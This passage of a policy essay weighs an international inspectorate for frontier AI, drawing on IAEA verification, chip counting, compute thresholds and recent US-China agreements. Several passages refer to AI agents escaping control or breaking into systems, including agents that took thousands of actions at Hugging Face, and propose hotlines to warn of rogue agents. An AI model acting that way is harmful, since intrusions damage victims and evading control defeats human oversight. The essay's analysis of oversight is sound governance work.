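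- **Protected conversations.** Employees would need a legal right to talk to inspectors without telling their employer.

The inspector would also need specific claims to check and a way to test them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature, because companies rarely make structured claims that an outsider could prove false, and no settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She therefore wants companies to publish the evidence about risk so that researchers can develop standards from it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers first state their safety claims and evaluators then try to disprove them. An international body could require claims in a common form long before it had the power to stop anyone, and its inspectors would learn from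 the answers which methods worked.

A body that held such information would attract thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, then probed its systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An inspectorate with files on every frontier developer would face far more capable attackers, and companies could fairly refuse to let it remove copies until it could protect them. It could start by reading the most sensitive material on the companies' premises, as the evaluators at OpenAI already do.

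## Whether compliance could be verified across borders, and whether the leading states would join

An inspector can read files on a company's premises only if the company's government lets the inspector into the country. The US and Chinese governments matter most for frontier AI, and neither is likely to hold back its own companies without some way of checking on the other. Good verification methods would remove that reason for staying out of an agreement, though both governments have others.

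### How the IAEA checks on a state

Most countries must declare to the IAEA all their nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. The agency then checks whether the declaration is "correct", meaning that the declared material is there, and "complete", meaning that the state has nothing else to declare. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same two questions for AI.

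Inspectors check correctness largely through bookkeeping, which they call material accounting. For each plant they calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant begins the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg, it should end with 550 kg. If inspectors find 547 kg, they need an explanation for the other 3 kg. Some may be stuck in pipes, and no scale is exact, so a small gap is normal. A gap too large to be measurement error suggests that someone has taken material. Between inspections, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record what moved.

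Completeness is harder to check, because inspectors have to look for things nobody has declared. They wipe surfaces with cloths, and laboratories search the cloths for microscopic particles. Particles of highly enriched uranium in a plant that supposedly makes only reactor fuel are strong evidence of undeclared work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also lists satellite images and public sources as methods.

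*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) sorts the IAEA's information into three streams: what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and everything else, including what other states volunteer. Analysts compare the three about once a year. Krawec thinks the system works because of this cross-checking. Camera footage, laboratory results or information from other states can expose a false declaration.

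### Which tools carry over to chips, data centres and models

Krawec went through 24 of the agency's tools and looked for an AI equivalent of each, asking how hard it would be to build, who would have to cooperate, who would want it and how soon it could start. She discusses three in detail:

- She rates a public database as highly feasible. The IAEA's version gathers news, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day, and its analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day sorting them. An AI version could track model releases, patents and chip shipments. Independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission.
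- Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. Developers already publish documents on each model's abilities and risks, and could add compute use, incidents and the detailed results of attempts to break their safeguards.
- A confidential inventory of all the hardware in a data centre gets a low rating, because no international body has the power to demand one.

These ratings mostly reflect how soon someone could start on each tool. The tools that could start soonest tend to reveal the least, since a database of public information contains only what companies have published or failed to keep secret. The inventory comes closest to material accounting, and the obstacle to it is political.

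In some ways chips are easier to count than uranium, because they have serial numbers and don't leave residue in pipes. But small losses can matter. Suppose a data centre should hold 115,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and inspectors count 114,200. The missing 800 are less than 1% of the total, but in about 15 days they could perform 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty.

| IAEA method | Nearest equivalent for AI | Main weakness |
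|---|---|---|
| Declarations | A register of data centres, chips and large training runs | A developer can misdescribe what a run is for |
| Material accounting | Counting chips by serial number | It shows where chips are but not what they compute |
| On-site inspection | Visits to data centres, chip factories and developers | Inspectors may see commercial and military secrets |
| Seals and cameras | Tamper-evident seals on racks, sensors on power and network cables, security features inside chips | Engineers have yet to build or properly test much of this |
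| Environmental sampling | Nothing close; heat and power use show that a data centre is busy | Once staff delete the files, a training run leaves no dust behind |
| Satellite images and public sources | The same, with electricity and customs records | They work best for very large sites |

The hardest part of verification is finding out what the chips are being used for. In reinforcement learning, much of the computing goes into generating attempts at tasks, which from outside looks a lot like answering customers. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually tell the difference by combining six largely independent approaches. Some rely on security features in the chips, some on monitoring devices attached to them, and others on people, such as protected whistleblowers. They judged each approach partly by how likely it was to quickly catch a highly motivated major government cheating,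 which is the right test for an agreement that has to bind the US and China. But many of the devices do not exist yet.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by how much cooperation each one needs. A state can monitor a rival without its consent by using satellites, energy data, customs records, financial intelligence and informants. Inspectors need permission to visit data centres, chip factories and developers, and chips that report their own location or use need new rules for the hardware. The methods that don't require consent would still work if a country expelled the inspectors, so an agreement should not depend entirely on the others.

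Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy is much more pessimistic. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), he calls verification of a comprehensive ban "practically impossible" because advanced work is secret and the technology spreads quickly and has many users. He is probably right about a comprehensive ban, but his argument is less convincing for rules about the largest data centres, which are expensive, use a great deal of electricity and are hard to hide. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack and colleagues made deliberately pessimistic assumptions about how hard verification would be and still found workable approaches for some agreements. They also think research now would lower the cost of verification later.

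Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges without being able to design one, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that checking an AI system's capabilities requires an inspector about as capable as the company under inspection. An international agency would struggle to hire enough inspectors that capable.

### What nuclear inspectors found, and what they could not compel

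In the early 1990s, the IAEA's samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. In Iraq, however, routine visits to declared sites missed a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Member states then drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, but only in states that agree to it.

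*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* credits the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) with uncovering Iran's undeclared enrichment plants in the early 2000s. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) gives credit first to Iranian whistleblowers, whose disclosures inspectors then confirmed. This suggests that legal protection for AI employees who talk to inspectors could matter as much as any verification device.

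The IAEA reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions that led to negotiations. Under a deal that took effect in 2016, Iran limited its nuclear programme and accepted extensive inspections. The US withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, which badly weakened the deal.

On 12 June 2025, Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day. More than a year later, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. The agency's last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kg, dates from 13 June 2025, and EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium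 Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that inspectors cannot update it.

*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the most recent quarter. IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran's ambassador to the agency replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Press TV is a state broadcaster, and the ambassador's argument doesn't remove the legal obligation. But any government considering registering its data centres will notice that declared sites were bombed. A register would also give attackers a list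 of targets, especially under a treaty like MIRI's, which allows attacks on data centres.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* during the war in June 2025. He argues that hardly anyone doubted the main findings of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but that this didn't prevent the war. He supports an IAEA for AI, but doesn't think it could settle what to do about a state that refuses to follow the rules.

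Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure enrichment, but the US and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. In AI, tracking the ten largest data centres may be quite feasible, but it would be much harder to track the top thousand, or to learn that a company has disabled a safety feature because it slowed down research. Inspectors may also have less time. The 2016 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year from a bomb, so that a violation would leave time for diplomacy. Brundage thinks the equivalent for AI could be months, but could conceivably be hours or less. He hopes trustworthy AI auditors could do the last-mile monitoring, though he admits nobody knows how well this would work.

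Wasil's other cases show how powerful states can block enforcement. In 2021 the OPCW found that Syria had violated the ban on chemical weapons and suspended its privileges, but Russia blocked stricter measures in the Security Council. The US and China both have vetoes there, so an AI agency could not rely on the Council to punish either of them. The agency would also need to carry out its strictest inspections in these two countries, which are unused to close inspection. As recognised nuclear powers, they are among the countries that nuclear inspectors treat most leniently, and they choose which of their civilian nuclear sites to open to the IAEA.

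### Why a model is harder to count than uranium

An inventory can reveal that uranium has been stolen, but not that an AI model has, because a thief can copy the model and leave the original untouched. A model with a trillion internal numbers, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The thief still needs chips to run it, but far fewer than the owner needed to train it.

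Someone can also reproduce part of a model's ability without stealing the model. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model on the answers. DeepSeek did this openly with its own models in January 2025, training six smaller ones on about 800,000 examples. A foreign developer can distill a model through an ordinary customer account. A treaty that counted only the operations used to train the weaker model would miss the much larger number used to train the strong one.

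The third difficulty is that training keeps getting more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ after *t* years. The last column of the table below uses the same chip speed as MIRI's treaty.

| Time | Operations for the same capability | H100s needed to finish in 100 days |
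|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | about 11,700 |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | about 1,950 |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | about 320 |
| After three years | 4.6 × 10²³ | about 54 |

Inspectors could easily find the data centre in the first row. By the last row, the training run would fit in a small cluster of the kind Scher and colleagues think states may struggle to find. To keep covering the same capability, a regulator would have to divide its threshold by six every year, and would soon have to inspect universities as well.

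The result depends heavily on the rate. At the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues used, the same training run would still need about 430 chips after three years. The table also assumes that whoever trains the model knows the best methods, which companies try to keep secret. It covers only a capability that has already been reached, and the most advanced models may continue to need very large clusters. Compute thresholds are therefore better at delaying the first developer to reach a capability than at stopping later ones.

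New figures from Anthropic suggest that compute thresholds already miss some of the first developers too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. He attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

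According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish went further the same day, saying that relying only on a threshold of 10²⁶ training FLOPs had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

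A user of the forum LessWrong drew a gloomier conclusion in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), noting that Anthropic's figures include reinforcement learning and worrying that unmonitored computers may soon be able to train dangerous models. Another user replied that Anthropic had said "most", so its largest models could have used more. That is a fair correction, but 10²⁶ operations is not much for a state. A government that had 12,000 spare H100s and knew Anthropic's methods could train a model with that much computation in about 100 days.

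### What could supplement a compute threshold

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats a compute threshold as a stand-in for what negotiators would ideally want, such as international approval of a safety case. The threshold is becoming less useful for this purpose. McCandlish wants rules based on what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as on the size of a training run.

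In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after the first phase of training. The usual measure is the loss, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word, or piece of a word, that came next. If *p* were always one in eight, the loss would be ln 8, or about 2.08. Developers would agree not to push the loss below a certain figure until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better.

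The loss reflects better algorithms as well as more chips, so it avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold. But Kaplan points out that it does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that a developer could cheat, for example by building a very capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would presumably score badly on ordinary text and so appear weaker than it was. They still think limits on perplexity could be a useful part of a larger scheme.

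In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that each company regularly disclose how it divides its computing and that an independent auditor verify the figures. Companies would then move computing from capabilities research to safety research and serving customers. In one example, the share for capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. Companies would probably argue over what counts as capabilities research. But better algorithms would not by themselves make the disclosures obsolete, and because the cap would apply to the whole company, a company could not avoid it by splitting a large training run into smaller ones.

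Anthropic has started to publish similar information in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents, and how it allocates compute.

All these measures require someone to look deep inside a company, which is difficult even within one country. Anthropic would be very unlikely to show an inspector from Beijing the evidence it removed from METR's published assessment, and DeepSeek would be just as reluctant to share such evidence with one from Washington. It would be more realistic for each country's own auditors to measure capabilities and research speed, while international inspectors count chips and check that the national auditors are competent. Each side would still have to trust some of what the other reported, but could check it against the number of chips.

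### What the US and China have agreed to

In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the US rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The administration repeated this position in New Delhi in February 2026 and at the Security Council that September. Tony Oweke, the former adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that persuading the US to support the UN would be "an extremely uphill task". He also pointed out that the US had introduced the first UN resolution on AI, so its position can change with its government.

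China has set up its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed in 2025. It signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 with 28 other countries. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (Xinhua, 2026) describes WAICO as an independent organisation that will promote cooperation and "ensure" that AI is beneficial, safe and fair.

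None of the aims that Xinhua reports for WAICO involves inspecting developers. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) places the organisation outside the UN system and reports that President Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years, which would help countries that need expertise. Guterres attended the signing, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi launched in 2023. WAICO could become a place to agree on standards, but for now it is stronger evidence that China wants to lead an international organisation than that it would let one inspect its data centres.

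The US rejects global bodies but has become more willing to deal with China directly. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reports that officials discussed a channel for AI concerns on 20 September. At the White House later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an alert system, though Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

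Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they agreed not to let AI launch major military operations without human involvement. This goes further than a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither country could easily check whether the other was complying. Harack and colleagues single out detailed rules for AI in weapons as facing severe political obstacles. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but the agreement is hard to assess without knowing what the guardrails are.

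Three days before the summit, the US tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Rented chips would complicate any inspection scheme, because a count of the chips inside China would miss them. According to Bessent, Chinese companies have ordered few of the Nvidia chips they may still buy because China is trying to develop its own, though he thinks it is many years behind. If China catches up, the US will lose some of its ability to track chips through the companies that make them.

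The US and China also have different interests in a limit on compute. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that a unilateral American slowdown is less risky than it sounds because the US's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute. As AI does more of the research, those chips amount to a larger workforce. But the same advantage gives the US a reason to refuse a treaty that would allow both countries equal compute, and China a reason to want one. A limit on how companies use their chips, such as the one Larsen and Dean propose, might be easier for the US to accept.

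If both joined a global body, they would probably want most of the power. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argues in *who watches the watchers* that arms control agreements between two countries have tended to include strong inspections, while those among many countries have offered more consultation but weaker inspections. In an AI agency with 190 members, most states could likewise be able to complain but only a few to inspect. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) suggests permanent seats or extra votes for the leading AI powers, which might persuade them to join but would not reassure other states.

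### What a body could do without them

Chesterman and Hall propose starting an agency without waiting for the United States or China, and the 21 countries behind the September call could do the same. Those countries would have a few ways to influence developers they could not inspect.

One source of leverage for the members is access to their markets. Suppose a developer earns $60 billion a year, $12 billion of it in member countries, and the members require three months of testing before release. If the company releases the model on time everywhere else, it loses at most $3 billion in sales, so it would probably accept the tests. If members demanded that it hold the model back worldwide, the delay could lose it $15 billion, more than it earns from them in a year, and it might leave their markets instead. Members could therefore protect their own customers, but they would have little influence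 over what the company did elsewhere or used internally. They would also need to be ready to do without the model, which can happen quickly, as the Dutch found in June 2026.

Chips look like a stronger lever. Brundage thinks computing supply chains should be easier to monitor than nuclear ones, since there is "only one TSMC and one ASML". TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced chips, and ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced ones. In theory, their governments could allow exports only to countries that accept inspections. As *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes, states rather than the IAEA apply nuclear export controls, and a chip scheme would also depend on states.

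Taiwan relies on the US for its defence and is not a member of the UN. ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives the US government a say in who may buy them. A coalition could hardly withhold chips from the US, and withholding them from China alone would make the agency an instrument of American policy. Chips already in data centres would also keep working after a cutoff. "Chips for Peace", which Cullen O'Keefe discusses on a Lawfare podcast, is a more plausible version. It is modelled on Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI and jointly enforce export controls, but the plan needs the US to lead it.

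Setting standards takes less power. Companies already write documents to satisfy European and Californian rules, and most would rather prepare one set of test results than twenty. A coalition that published good tests could therefore influence American developers without any authority over them. But the tests would become outdated unless those developers let the coalition's experts see their newest models.

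A coalition could probably do most on its own in incident reporting, because the victims have much of the evidence. Hugging Face recorded thousands of actions by OpenAI's agents before anyone knew whose they were, and Australian officials could examine their own government's database. If victims in 20 countries sent their records to one office, its staff might recognise the same agents in several places and warn others within hours. Krawec's public database could support this work from the beginning. The office could not make a developer hand over its logs, but it could publish what the victims had seen and ask the developer to explain it.

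### A narrow agreement that both might accept

The US and China are most likely to accept an agreement that reveals few secrets, needs no inspectors, and helps each country even if the other is not fully honest. A promise to warn each other about escaped or misbehaving AI agents comes close to meeting these conditions. Brundage observes that people generally don't want AI to go rogue, whatever else they disagree about.

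Such a promise is also easier to check than a limit on training. If an American company's agents break into a Chinese hospital and no warning arrives, the hospital's records can show that something happened. The United States and the Soviet Union could similarly check their 1988 agreement to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, because both had satellites that could detect them. An AI agent's origin may be less obvious than a missile's launch site, though. Neither the United States nor China would give notice of a deliberate cyberattack, and each could pass off an attack as an accident.

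The alert system that Trump and Xi agreed on in September could become an agreement of this kind, but it has no published rules. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. A workable version might require each country to warn the other within 24 hours of discovering that a model had entered a computer system there without permission. The warning would include the model's name and the network addresses involved, so that the other side could find and block it. Each government would also have to make its own companies report quickly, though even a perfect hotline would have carried no warning during the week that OpenAI took to trace the Hugging Face attack.

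Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could settle these details there without creating an institution or admitting inspectors. If the alerts proved reliable, the two governments could add shared tests of whether AI models can help people make biological weapons, which both have reason to fear, and then advance notice of very large training runs. That notice would be the first step that neither government could check from its own records, so it would have to wait for better monitoring equipment or permission to visit.
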